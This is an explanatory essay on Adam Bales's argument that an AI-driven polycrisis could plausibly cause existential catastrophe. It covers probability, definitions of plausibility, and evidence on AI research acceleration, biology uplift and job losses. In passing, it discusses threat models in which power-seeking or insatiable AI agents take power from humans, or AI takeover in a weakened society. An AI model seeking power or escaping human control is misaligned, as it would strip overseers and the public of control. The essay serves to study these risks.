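# Arguing that a polycrisis catastrophe is plausible without arguing that it is inevitable

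## What the argument claims and what it leaves open

A polycrisis is a group of crises that worsen one another, so that together they do more damage than they would separately. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales argued that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a polycrisis severe enough to ruin humanity's prospects permanently. He claimed only that this is plausible enough to deserve more study, not that it will happen or even that it probably will. People often argue this way about unprecedented disasters, and readers can misunderstand them. Critics may rebut a prediction that nobody made, and supporters may mistake the argument for proof that the danger is large.

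### The terms

The French theorists Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word "polycrisis" in the 1990s. Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, later used it for Europe's simultaneous migration, financial and Brexit crises. In 2022 the historian Adam Tooze applied it to the war in Ukraine, climate change and the pandemic, and the word became widely used after the World Economic Forum met at Davos in January 2023. Critics replied that crises have always overlapped, or that the word hides the economic interests behind these crises.

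In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) tried to turn the buzzword into a research concept. On their definition, a global polycrisis occurs when crises in several worldwide systems, such as finance and food, become causally linked and this seriously worsens the outlook for humanity. Crises in the same year form a polycrisis only if they affect one another. The financial crisis of 2008–09 qualifies because it combined with limits on oil supply and long-standing stresses in food production to cause bankruptcies, food price rises and political unrest around the world.

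A polycrisis, as Lawrence and colleagues define it, need not be catastrophic. They count the oil shocks of the 1970s as a probable earlier case, and the world recovered from those. So accepting that AI will cause a polycrisis doesn't commit a reader to any view about whether humanity's prospects will end.

Philosophers call that outcome an existential catastrophe. Bales uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the standard example, but Ord also includes a collapse of civilisation from which there is no recovery and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. The bar is so high that a war that killed a billion people would not meet it if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

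Bales uses "threat model" to mean a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. The best-known threat model concerns AI systems that seek power and take it from humans. *Threat Models (AI)*, a page on the LessWrong forum, credits the researcher Rohin Shah with a more demanding version that requires both a development model, which explains how artificial general intelligence comes about, and a risk model, which explains how it then leads to existential catastrophe. Bales focuses almost entirely on the risk model and assumes most of the development model.

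### What Bales sets out to show

His model consists of three claims:

- HARMS: AI will cause harm in several distinct ways, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, each of which Bales calls a harm factor.
- INTERACTION: these harm factors will together do much more harm than the sum of what each would do in isolation.
- CATASTROPHE: the resulting harm will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

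Bales does not assert the model, so its three claims are not forecasts, even though all three use the word "will". He does assert that each claim is plausible enough, given the stakes, to make it worth asking what would follow from it.

He hopes to have shown that the threat model is "sufficiently plausible to call for further evaluation". He writes that he has not shown a catastrophic polycrisis to be inevitable "or even that it's more likely than not", and that he is not describing the most probable future. Further evaluation might reveal a need for mitigation, he adds, but he does not think he has established one. He offers two ideas about where mitigation might start, which he labels conjectures: limiting the concentration of power, and protecting society's capacity to deliberate and cooperate.

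Bales compares his project to NASA's risk modelling, in which engineers ask how a space mission could go badly wrong without first proving that it will. The comparison is a little looser than his conclusion. In the comparison, he refers to failures plausible enough to call for "exploration or mitigation", but he concludes only that a polycrisis catastrophe is plausible enough to call for exploration.

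The argument also depends on assumptions about the future that Bales states but does not argue for. He supposes that in the coming decades no single actor will dominate the world, that change will stay slow enough for people, helped by AI tools, to keep up, and that nobody will build AI agents with insatiable goals. He also supposes that AI will become far more capable and spread through the economy, the military and research. He considers this scenario plausible enough to prepare for.

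Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed the model most similar to this one in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She calls the familiar picture, in which a superintelligent system causes one abrupt disaster, "decisive". She contrasts it with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller AI-driven disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2040, a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents, and a world already weakened by manipulation, surveillance and mass unemployment cannot recover.

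Bales regards the two papers as complementary. Kasirzadeh relies partly on systems analysis, the abstract study of how disturbances spread through connected parts, and partly on that single speculative story. Bales works at a level between these, describing general mechanisms by which one harm makes another worse. Her story ends in collapse, whereas some of his outcomes involve no crash, such as a world in which power settles into a few hands and stays there. Bales thinks the difference in framing and evidence makes the case for the whole family of threat models more robust. That seems right up to a point, but both papers cite some of the same work on automation, so they give less support than two independent findings would. Other writers have since adopted the distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies it to systemic risks and lists mass unemployment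 and power concentration as accumulative.

### Conditional probability and expected value

Two pieces of elementary probability help to pin down what Bales has and has not claimed.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is the case. Suppose a commuter's bus runs late on 20 mornings out of 100, and on 10 of those 20 the commuter misses the train. The probability of missing the train given a late bus is 10/20, or 50%. On the other 80 mornings, the commuter misses the train 4 times, or 5% of the time. The overall probability of missing the train is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.14, or 14%.

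For a catastrophe C and a set of assumptions A, the same rule reads:

P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A)

Bales's argument bears on P(C | A), the probability of catastrophe given his assumptions. To find the overall probability of catastrophe, we also need to know how likely those assumptions are and how likely catastrophe would be if they were false.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Kasirzadeh's medical example, a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving incorrect advice and the average liability claim costs $500,000, so the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. A hospital would pay that much on average over a great many consultations, but many decision theorists also use the calculation for choices that people face only once.

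Kasirzadeh brings up expected value because it is one of four things that people mean by "risk". The others are an unwanted event that may occur, the cause of such an event, and its probability. This ambiguity obscures a lot of disagreement. "AI polycrisis is a serious risk" could mean that the probability is high, or that the probability multiplied by the loss is high, and a person can consistently deny the first while accepting the second.

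In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Before the explosion, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the chance at about 1 in 100. With a crew of seven, the expected loss per launch is 0.07 lives on the engineers' estimate and 0.00007 on the managers' figure. Even on the engineers' estimate, about 99 launches in 100 would avoid disaster. NASA could have had a good reason to delay the launch without believing that an explosion was inevitable, or even likely.

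### Five claims that people run together

Writers on catastrophe slide easily between claims that need very different support. At least five are in play here.

| Claim about the catastrophe | Its probability | What it would take to establish the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible | Above zero | A coherent course of events that contradicts nothing we know |
| It is plausible enough to study | High enough for study to repay its cost | Some support for every step, and a view of what study costs and could achieve |
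| It has a particular probability | A stated figure or range | A defined event and period, and data, a model or calibrated judgement that yields the figure |
| It is likely | Above one half | Reasons that outweigh everything that might prevent it |
| It is inevitable | One | Proof that no policy, accident or adaptation could prevent it |

Claims that a catastrophe is possible, plausible, likely or inevitable run roughly from weakest to strongest. Giving a particular probability makes a claim more precise but not necessarily stronger, since the probability can be tiny. The claims are also open to different objections. One workable method of averting the catastrophe is enough to refute the claim that it is inevitable, but the catastrophe is still plausible unless there is good reason to expect that people will use that method in time.

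It is possible to argue that a catastrophe is plausible without arguing that it is inevitable, because a probability above zero doesn't require certainty, and even a low probability can matter when the loss is large enough. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) contains the simplest version of this reasoning. It defends an argument for existential risk from AI, concedes that a philosophical thesis which would undermine that argument might be true, and points out that "a risk is a nonzero probability that something will go wrong". Doubt about the argument lowers the probability without taking it to zero, so the conclusion that there is a risk still holds.

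A polycrisis catastrophe is possible, but showing this establishes little, because nearly every coherent disaster story has some probability above zero, including stories that don't merit serious attention. Bales needs a stronger claim, which he expresses as "sufficiently plausible".

### A number, a lower bound or a reason to look

It is harder to say how much he commits himself to by calling the catastrophe "sufficiently plausible." His argument might support a specific probability, a minimum probability, or only a reason to investigate further.

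The argument does not support a numerical probability of catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list what such a probability would need: a defined event, a deployment context, a time span, and the evidence and assumptions behind the estimate. They describe pathways and barriers in detail, with equations, but decline to give a figure because their framework has no way to convert a description of a pathway into a probability. Bales defines his event and loosely indicates a period of years or decades, but he has no model that would produce an estimate. He also deliberately sets aside the ways in which AI might reduce the same harms, which an estimate would have to include.

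*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to one survey question. The 10% is a record of the models' answers, and it covers existential risk from AI in general, so it could not be used as the probability of a polycrisis catastrophe even if it were well founded. Kauk notes that human judgements of that risk diverge widely.

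Any minimum probability that Bales's argument supports is a minimum for P(C | A), the probability of the catastrophe given his assumptions. His claim that study is worthwhile might seem to imply a particular minimum, since study may only be worthwhile above some probability, but he names no such threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe has at least a 2% probability given his assumptions. If the assumptions have a 50% probability, the overall probability is at least 1%. If they have only a 5% probability, that minimum drops to 0.1%. A reader who expects AI to advance too fast for human institutions to follow could accept every step of Bales's argument and still assign this route a small probability, while worrying a great deal about other routes. Bales's partial reply is that his assumptions may matter even if they hold only for a short period.

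The modest reading fits Bales's text best. He calls all three of his pathways to existential catastrophe speculative and says that each deserves reflection and exploration. On this reading, he claims only that nobody is currently entitled to be confident that the probability of such a catastrophe is negligible, not that it exceeds some minimum. Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it, so for an existential catastrophe most of the burden of proof falls on the person who wants to set the concern aside. This gives Bales a reason to investigate the pathways but no estimate of their probability, and it leaves open how he would exclude the many other speculative stories that nobody has examined either.

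A threat model that gives no probability can still change other estimates of risk. Kate Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, applies Kasirzadeh's distinction to a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne for calculating the probability that AI destroys humanity. Their model includes four ways humanity could survive, any one of which is enough. One is a technical plateau, where AI never becomes powerful enough to be a threat. Vredenburgh objects that a plateau wouldn't protect humanity if the danger is accumulative, because widespread AI of more ordinary ability could keep weakening institutions until some shock brought them down. If Vredenburgh is right, the model overstates humanity's chance of survival. Nobody can yet say by how much, and Kasirzadeh lists quantifying accumulative risk among the problems her paper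 leaves unsolved.

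## What it means to call a catastrophe plausible

Bales's conclusion depends on the word "plausible", but the researchers who use that word professionally don't agree on what it means. Most of them work in scenario planning, where a group writes several contrasting stories about the future to test its plans, or in technology assessment, which studies how new technologies may affect society. Every good scenario is supposed to be plausible, yet Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, found no consensus on how to define or apply the term.

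Some researchers use the word "plausible" to rule out remote possibilities. Hopster, who writes about how moral values may change, thinks analysts should leave out possibilities with no serious chance of coming true because they are a distraction, but he adds that few people have thought about where exactly to draw the line. Others use the word to make people consider futures they would otherwise dismiss. Bales needs it for both purposes, because he wants readers to consider an unfamiliar danger and has to explain why it deserves attention when countless other imaginable dangers don't.

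### Four definitions

In *(Im)Plausibility²*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann gives "plausible" a fixed place in a ranking that runs from the merely imaginable to the real. Anything free of contradiction is logically possible, including a mountain of gold the size of Manhattan but not a circle with corners. To be physically possible, something must obey the laws of nature, which rules out perpetual motion machines. To be technically possible, it must stay within the limits of the planet and of human ability, which rules out the gold mountain. A feasible scenario must also fit the infrastructure, money, law and social attitudes of a particular world, and must not defeat its own purpose. For example, an economy run on hydrogen isn't feasible as long as making the hydrogen takes more energy than it yields.

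In Nordmann's ranking, plausibility comes after feasibility. A feasible scenario is plausible if we can imagine it fairly easily and "if it actually came about we should not be terribly surprised". Public transport by horse-drawn bus is feasible, since cities once had it, but it isn't plausible today. Nordmann brings in probability only after plausibility, and it may be high or low. Assessors first take a harm seriously and then work out how likely it is, and they may find it too unlikely to count as a risk. So on this ranking, Bales can consistently call a catastrophe plausible without calling it likely.

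Nordmann supports Bales less on stakes. He treats "plausible" as another word for "serious possibility", and says that "serious" mixes likelihood, consequence and concern. But he denies that an enormous consequence can make up for a tiny likelihood. His example is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole, which he considers implausible despite the stakes. Bales asks whether each of his own claims is plausible enough given what is at stake. Nordmann could accept that as a rule about when to investigate, but not as a reason to call a claim plausible. He also thinks that anyone who studies a scenario implicitly claims that it is plausible and takes on the burden of proving that, whereas Price puts most of the burden on people who want to ignore a possible catastrophe.

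*The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* (Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage, 2022) reviews existing definitions and concludes that a judgement of plausibility combines how likely something is with how good the supporting knowledge is. It recommends stating both, with the likelihood given as an imprecise probability (a range such as 1% to 10%) and the strength of the knowledge judged separately. *Contributions to Risk Analysis* (Glette-Iversen, 2024) acknowledges that many people choose the word "plausible" because it lets them avoid precision, but argues that prudent use requires some precision about both parts.

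*Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2017) discusses criteria for grading knowledge as weak, moderate or strong, based on how reasonable the assumptions are, how much reliable data there is, whether experts agree, and how well the process is understood. Suppose an engineer assigns a 1% annual probability both to a flood on a river with a century of records and to the failure of a dam of an untried design. Another month of study would probably change the first figure little, but could easily change the second by a factor of ten.

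In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013) rely on evidence alone. They count a scenario as sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable", or able to happen. They turned this into a set of indications that scenario writers can check, and tried them on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. Nordmann warns that even precedent, the most obvious evidence that something can happen, doesn't always settle whether it is plausible. For example, after a convicted offender has spent fifteen years in prison and treatment, people can reasonably disagree about whether the original crime makes another one plausible, because the treatment may have changed the person.

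The economist G. L. S. Shackle used disbelief to judge how possible an outcome is. Derbyshire explains in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that Shackle had decision-makers ask themselves how surprised they would be if an outcome occurred, given their current view of the world. The scale runs from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to complete astonishment, for one that seems impossible because so much stands in its way.

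Shackle preferred degrees of surprise to probabilities partly because probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose a government gives three possible outcomes of a policy probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Then somebody thinks of a fourth outcome and gives it 10%. The first three must now share 90%, although nobody has learned anything that counts against them. Degrees of surprise have no fixed total, so the government could add the fourth outcome without changing the others. The usual reply is to reserve some probability for "something else" from the start. Shackle thought this merely admitted that the list was incomplete. He also thought the other figures would still have to change. They don't have to if the new outcome takes its share from the reserve, but it is hard to say how much to reserve for outcomes nobody has thought of.

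His other objection concerned what he called crucial decisions, which change the circumstances in which people make them. Nobody can repeat such a decision and count the results, and an existential catastrophe is at least as hard to repeat. Derbyshire's example of a crucial decision is the oil company Shell cutting its production capacity in response to the oil crises of the 1970s, after its planners had worked through a similar scenario. The planners deliberately put no probabilities on their scenarios, because people lost interest in examining futures that seemed unlikely but could do great damage.

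### One claim under all four

The table applies these definitions to a claim based on one of Bales's three pathways: in the coming decades, AI-driven unemployment, disinformation and surveillance will worsen one another until a small group gains permanent power. None of the researchers above has judged this claim, so the table gives the verdicts that seem to follow from their definitions.

| Definition | Verdict on the claim | What could change the verdict |
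|---|---|---|
| Nordmann: feasible, easy to imagine and not very surprising | Doubtful in today's world, where rival states and institutions limit anyone's power; perhaps plausible in the world that Bales assumes | Judging the claim against a different world |
| Glette-Iversen and colleagues: likelihood plus strength of knowledge | A wide range of probabilities that reaches almost to zero, with weak knowledge behind it | Better knowledge, which could narrow or move the range |
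| Wiek and colleagues: enough evidence that it could occur | Probably yes for the separate harms, arguable for their interaction, and probably no for power that lasts forever | Evidence that some mechanism could make such power permanent |
| Shackle: degree of surprise | Mild surprise for a person who sees few obstacles, great surprise for one who sees many | Discovering an obstacle, or losing confidence in one |

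Definitions of plausibility differ most in how they treat ignorance. Nobody knows much about whether a future regime equipped with AI could hold power indefinitely. For Wiek and colleagues, plausibility requires evidence that the thing could occur, so this ignorance counts against the claim. On Shackle's scale it counts in favour, because a person who knows of no obstacle has little reason to be surprised. Bales sometimes reasons as Shackle does, arguing that a society run largely by AI systems would have no precedent, so we should be more open to the possibility that it would cause unprecedented harm. That may be right, but the same reasoning would support many other claims about things nobody understands.

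The two-part definition is probably the most useful for Bales's purpose. A range that includes worrying figures, combined with weak knowledge, is a natural reason to do more research, whereas just calling a catastrophe "plausible" doesn't show whether research would help. But Bales would have to commit to some range, however wide. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, likewise argue that scenario planners should stop treating plausibility and probability as an either/or choice.

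### Plausibility squared

Nordmann's verdict in the table depends on which world we have in mind, and he thinks this causes most of the trouble with claims about the future. If machines could read minds, it would be plausible for the police to arrest people before they committed a crime, but the mind-reading itself isn't easy to believe. Conversely, a climate catastrophe is plausible, but it may still be implausible that people living through one would hang huge mirrors between the Earth and the Sun.

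A novel or thought experiment only has to be plausible within its imagined world. If somebody presents that world as our future, we also have to judge how plausible it is that our world will turn into it. Nordmann calls this combination "plausibility squared". He suggests that somebody might devise an index to weigh the two judgements together, but knows of none. Without one, a reader who is confident in one judgement can easily overlook doubts about the other.

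Bales first judges his assumed world plausible enough to prepare for, and then judges his three claims plausible inside it. There is a third layer, because he drops some of the assumptions when he reaches CATASTROPHE. He explains that they were meant to limit only where the inquiry starts, so a world that begins with no dominant power can end with extreme concentration of power. He also argues that an AI takeover is more plausible in a society already weakened by a polycrisis. To assess that pathway, a reader has to judge how plausible a takeover is within a polycrisis, how plausible a polycrisis is within the assumed world, and how plausible the assumed world is.

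Nordmann advises stating the assumptions openly or avoiding such claims altogether. Bales states his assumptions unusually well, numbering the main ones and saying what each is meant to exclude.

Nordmann wants people who disagree about whether a future is plausible to take the future out of the claim, and he describes two ways to do it. The first is to treat the imagined world as only imagined. We can then ask whether we would want to live in it, and whether that should affect which research we fund now, but we no longer claim that it is coming. The second is to restate the claim as a direct extension of trends already under way. Much of HARMS could be restated this way, since language models can already help with phishing emails and a handful of countries develop most of the advanced models, but permanent rule by a small group could not. Bales's assumption that AI will equal or exceed humans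 at many tasks is somewhere in between, and it comes closer to describing the present as AI improves. Nordmann expects many claims to fail this second test, and suspects that perhaps all of them should.

This seems too strict for unprecedented dangers. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, point out that people routinely expect the future to continue the past, although sudden jumps are common and do much to shape it. Planners who considered only present trends continuing would miss those jumps. Nordmann himself notes that the real world contains much that once seemed implausible.

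He could instead diagnose what is wrong with the present world and try to improve it, without predicting anything. Someone who had never considered the catastrophe could defend Bales's two ideas for mitigation, limiting concentrated power and protecting deliberation, on those grounds. But that defense wouldn't tell us how much effort the two ideas deserve compared with other good causes, and the possibility of catastrophe might make a large difference to how much they deserve.

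Nordmann also worries that a future world's inhabitants will have different expectations and values from ours, and that we can't adopt their point of view in advance. This affects Bales's pathway of systemic control loss, in which people gradually hand over most important decisions to AI. Some versions of the resulting world would be miserable by any standard. In others, people might live comfortably but fall short of what humanity could have achieved, and whether that counts as an existential catastrophe depends on values they may not share with us.

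### What people hear in the word

Scenario planners often ask for outcomes that are extreme "yet still plausible", hoping that people will think more boldly than if asked what is probable. Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether the word "plausible" has that effect. They recruited 264 native English speakers with university degrees through Prolific and showed them diagrams of causes that could raise or lower monthly COVID-19 deaths in England (2,989 in August 2021) and the median UK house price (£264,244 that month). Participants then gave a high and a low value for deaths six months later or house prices a year later.

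The experiment had a 3 × 2 design. Each participant gave high and low values that were "surprising", "plausible" or "probable", with the same word used throughout. For each topic, half the diagrams were simple and half were complex, with more causes and links between them. The table shows the average gap between the high and low values.

| Prompt | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram |
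|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

"Surprising" produced wider ranges than "plausible" or "probable" on both topics. The researchers measured the size of each effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. For house prices, d was 0.66 against "plausible" and 0.85 against "probable". For deaths, it was 0.29 and 0.33. The answers behind the figure of 39,935 deaths had a standard deviation of about 124,000, so a few enormous guesses probably account for much of the effect on deaths. With complex diagrams, however, the "surprising" range for deaths was slightly narrower than the "plausible" one.

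"Plausible" and "probable" differed much less, with a small difference for house prices (d = 0.27) and no statistically significant difference for deaths (d = 0.19). Even the house price result is fragile. With complex diagrams, the "plausible" range was narrower than the "probable" one, and the reported p-values match one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. On the more common two-tailed test, neither the house price result nor the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" for deaths would be significant at the usual 5% level.

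The researchers also expected complex diagrams to produce wider ranges, since more causes leave more room for unforeseen effects, but they found no significant effect on either topic. They suggest that opposite effects may have cancelled out: a complex diagram might help some people see how a small change could grow, while others lose track of it and fall back on what has happened before. The polycrisis argument consists largely of links between causes, and this result doesn't support the idea that showing people more of those links will make them imagine more extreme outcomes.

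Afterwards, participants rated how well eleven statements fitted their word. In the group given "surprising", the statements about probability and plausibility clustered together. In the other two groups, statements such as "likely to happen" formed one cluster, and statements about a coherent, compelling story with nothing to block it largely formed another. The researchers conclude that people interpret the two words similarly, which seems slightly too strong. Many people may roughly think of plausibility as a good story without obstacles, even if this hardly changes the numbers they give.

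The participants were online volunteers, not experts, and they worked alone for about twenty minutes, whereas a real scenario exercise can take a group several days. They also estimated familiar quantities from a known starting value, which is very different from judging an event that has never happened. The researchers sized the sample to detect a medium effect, so they could have missed a small difference between "plausible" and "probable".

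Still, the experiment gives Bales a practical reason to keep repeating that he doesn't mean "likely", because some readers will take "a polycrisis catastrophe is plausible" as a statement about probability. Researchers who want to explore the worst cases might do better to ask, as Shackle did, what would surprise them.

### Showing how something could happen

Philosophers of science face a similar problem with simplified models, which often show how something could have come about without showing that it did. They call the result a how-possibly explanation. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, set out an account of what distinguishes these from ordinary explanations, and the same author develops it in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling* (2023). An ordinary explanation has the form "p because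 q". A how-possibly explanation has the form:

It is possible that (p because q)

The word "possible" applies to the whole explanation, so the cause, the effect, or the connection between them may be hypothetical. For Bales, p is an existential catastrophe and q is a set of interacting harms. Neither has occurred on the scale he describes, so the explanation depends almost entirely on the "because". The harms have to bring about the catastrophe, and a coherent story in which they merely happen first isn't enough.

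The person offering the explanation also has to say what they mean by "possible", which could be anything from the explanation not contradicting itself to it being compatible with known causes. Philosophers often choose epistemic possibility, which means that nothing we know rules the explanation out. Verreault-Julien points out that, paradoxically, the less we know, the more explanations are possible in this sense.

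In early 2021, some people developed unusual blood clots after receiving the AstraZeneca vaccine against COVID-19. A haematologist could name several possible causes, including the vaccine's viral vector, an additive, and something in the production process, but didn't know which was right. A layperson would have had a longer list because they could rule out fewer explanations, but nobody would have preferred that list. Later data supported the view that the vaccine caused the clots, and experiments suggested that the vector was responsible.

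The same applies to stories about AI. A person who knows little about power grids, epidemics or constitutional law can easily imagine a blackout, an outbreak and a constitutional crisis happening together, so it means little that they can't rule out a catastrophe. The story is more plausible if people who know these systems well have looked for a reason it couldn't happen and haven't found one.

A good how-possibly explanation therefore includes at least one link that could have failed a test. Verreault-Julien describes research on why tigers are orange when green would seem to hide them better. Possibly their prey are red-green colour-blind, so orange works as well as green. Researchers measured how quickly human volunteers spotted coloured targets in simulated forest and desert scenes, some of them altered to imitate colour-blind vision. They then trained a neural network to estimate detection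 times for all 16.8 million colours in a standard range, and checked 25 of its estimates on volunteers. If orange had been easy to spot in the altered scenes, that would have counted against the explanation. The research doesn't prove that tigers evolved their colour for this reason, because other factors could have been responsible.

Verreault-Julien adds that an explanation with little support can still be worth pursuing if it is promising, which is close to what Bales claims for his threat model. Being promising is different from being plausible. A speculative possibility may be worth a quick check, and a well-supported one may not be worth studying further if there is nothing more to learn about it.

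In *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly*, Persson distinguishes two kinds of explanation that help in judging Bales's evidence. A potential explanation describes one way something might come about, often alongside several rivals, and is mainly useful for mapping the possibilities. A partial explanation is meant to establish that a mechanism really exists, but it leaves out many of the details. Kasirzadeh's story of blackouts in 2040 is a potential explanation. Bales comes closer to a partial one when he argues that some harms use up the capacity society needs to deal with others. He points to the COVID-19 pandemic in the UK, which at its peaks left the health system with little spare capacity. The mechanism is real, although in that case a virus set it off, and the country recovered. Bales has only potential explanations for the last step, from a weakened society to the permanent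 loss of humanity's potential.

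## The evidence for each step from separate harms to catastrophe

The evidence for Bales's model is strongest for the first step and weakest for the last. Researchers can measure many of the separate harms he lists. History and some mathematical models help show how harms combine, though mostly in cases that don't involve AI. For the last step, in which a badly damaged world permanently loses its potential, he has to rely almost entirely on reasoning about what might happen.

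In Sienicki and Sienicki's pathway-and-barrier approach, an analyst writes out every transition between an initial failure and a permanent loss, then asks what would cause each one and what might block it. Each transition needs its own evidence, so proof that AI can cause serious disruption doesn't count as proof that people would fail to recover.

### The assumed world in late 2026

Bales's assumption that the world will be multipolar is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because it requires only that no single actor be able to do as it likes even if the rest of the world unites against it. The world met this standard even after the Cold War, because other countries and large corporations could still restrain the United States. It still does in 2026, and one company or country could gain a large lead in AI without changing that.

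His assumption about pace is harder to defend. He expects AI to speed up social and technological change and people to suffer because they adapt too slowly, but he rules out radical change over weeks, days or hours. Some of the best evidence on this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

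The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports the conclusion.

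At double the earlier pace, two years of progress fit into one, which is still far slower than the upheaval over days or weeks that Bales rules out. A pace that kept rising would be a bigger problem for him. If it doubled again every year, the fifth year would contain 32 years of progress at the old rate. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence, partly because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is more alarmed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors, less than a year away. Bales's assumption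 looks safe for now but doubtful over the "coming decades" to which he applies it.

Bales also expects people to keep up partly by using AI tools, but those tools are improving unevenly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. On METR's largely software tasks, that length was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also scored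 philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Governments mostly need judgement to respond to new technology, so AI may for now be better at speeding up change than at helping people manage it.

There is already some delay in assessing new models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by specialists with inside access, came out in November but covered Anthropic's models of mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "control lag" for this kind of mismatch, in which important changes arrive faster than people can assess them and respond. They add that a lag doesn't prove that safeguards are failing, because existing restrictions may cover the new abilities and a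 company can delay deployment.

Bales's assumption that nobody will build insatiable agents is the hardest to test. He gives four reasons why it might hold. Current techniques may naturally produce agents with limited aims, and such agents may be more useful because they are more predictable. Tools that people supervise may also work better than independent agents, which are unreliable, and regulation may restrict which agents developers can build. METR's measurements of task length somewhat weaken the claim that agents are unreliable, because models now complete much longer tasks, but they don't bear on the other three reasons. An agent that can do 27 hours of work may still stop when it has finished. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, and evidence about the first is only weak evidence about the second. A single developer anywhere could also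 make the assumption false by building an insatiable agent.

### The separate harms

HARMS requires little evidence because it claims only that AI causes harm in several ways that are natural and useful to consider separately. Bales includes "natural and useful" to rule out arbitrary divisions, such as counting disinformation on Mondays and disinformation on Tuesdays as two harms. He discusses seven harms: cyberattacks, surveillance and the inference of private facts, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment and lower wages, and the concentration of wealth and power. HARMS can be true even if some of these never happen.

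Several of these harms already happen on a small scale, so HARMS is close to true as it stands. But the later steps need harms large enough to strain whole societies, and the evidence about their size is mixed. Bales finished his paper in February 2025 and describes this part as a snapshot, so it needs updating.

Biological weapons are the most alarming of these harms. By early 2025, language models performed as well as experts on some biology tests, but Bales judged that they probably added little to the risk of more groups acquiring such weapons. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that test scores aren't enough to assess this risk. The relevant quantity is uplift, the extra ability that AI gives someone compared with a similar person using ordinary sources, and success on an information task doesn't establish success in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in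 Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) measured uplift directly in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

This result is reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models. It is less informative about the much stronger models of late 2026, or about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that beginners lack and might gain more from advice. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't rule out a modest effect.

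Labour data are also mixed. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026) reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that call centre employment has fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Yet the Philippine industry association says that its contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

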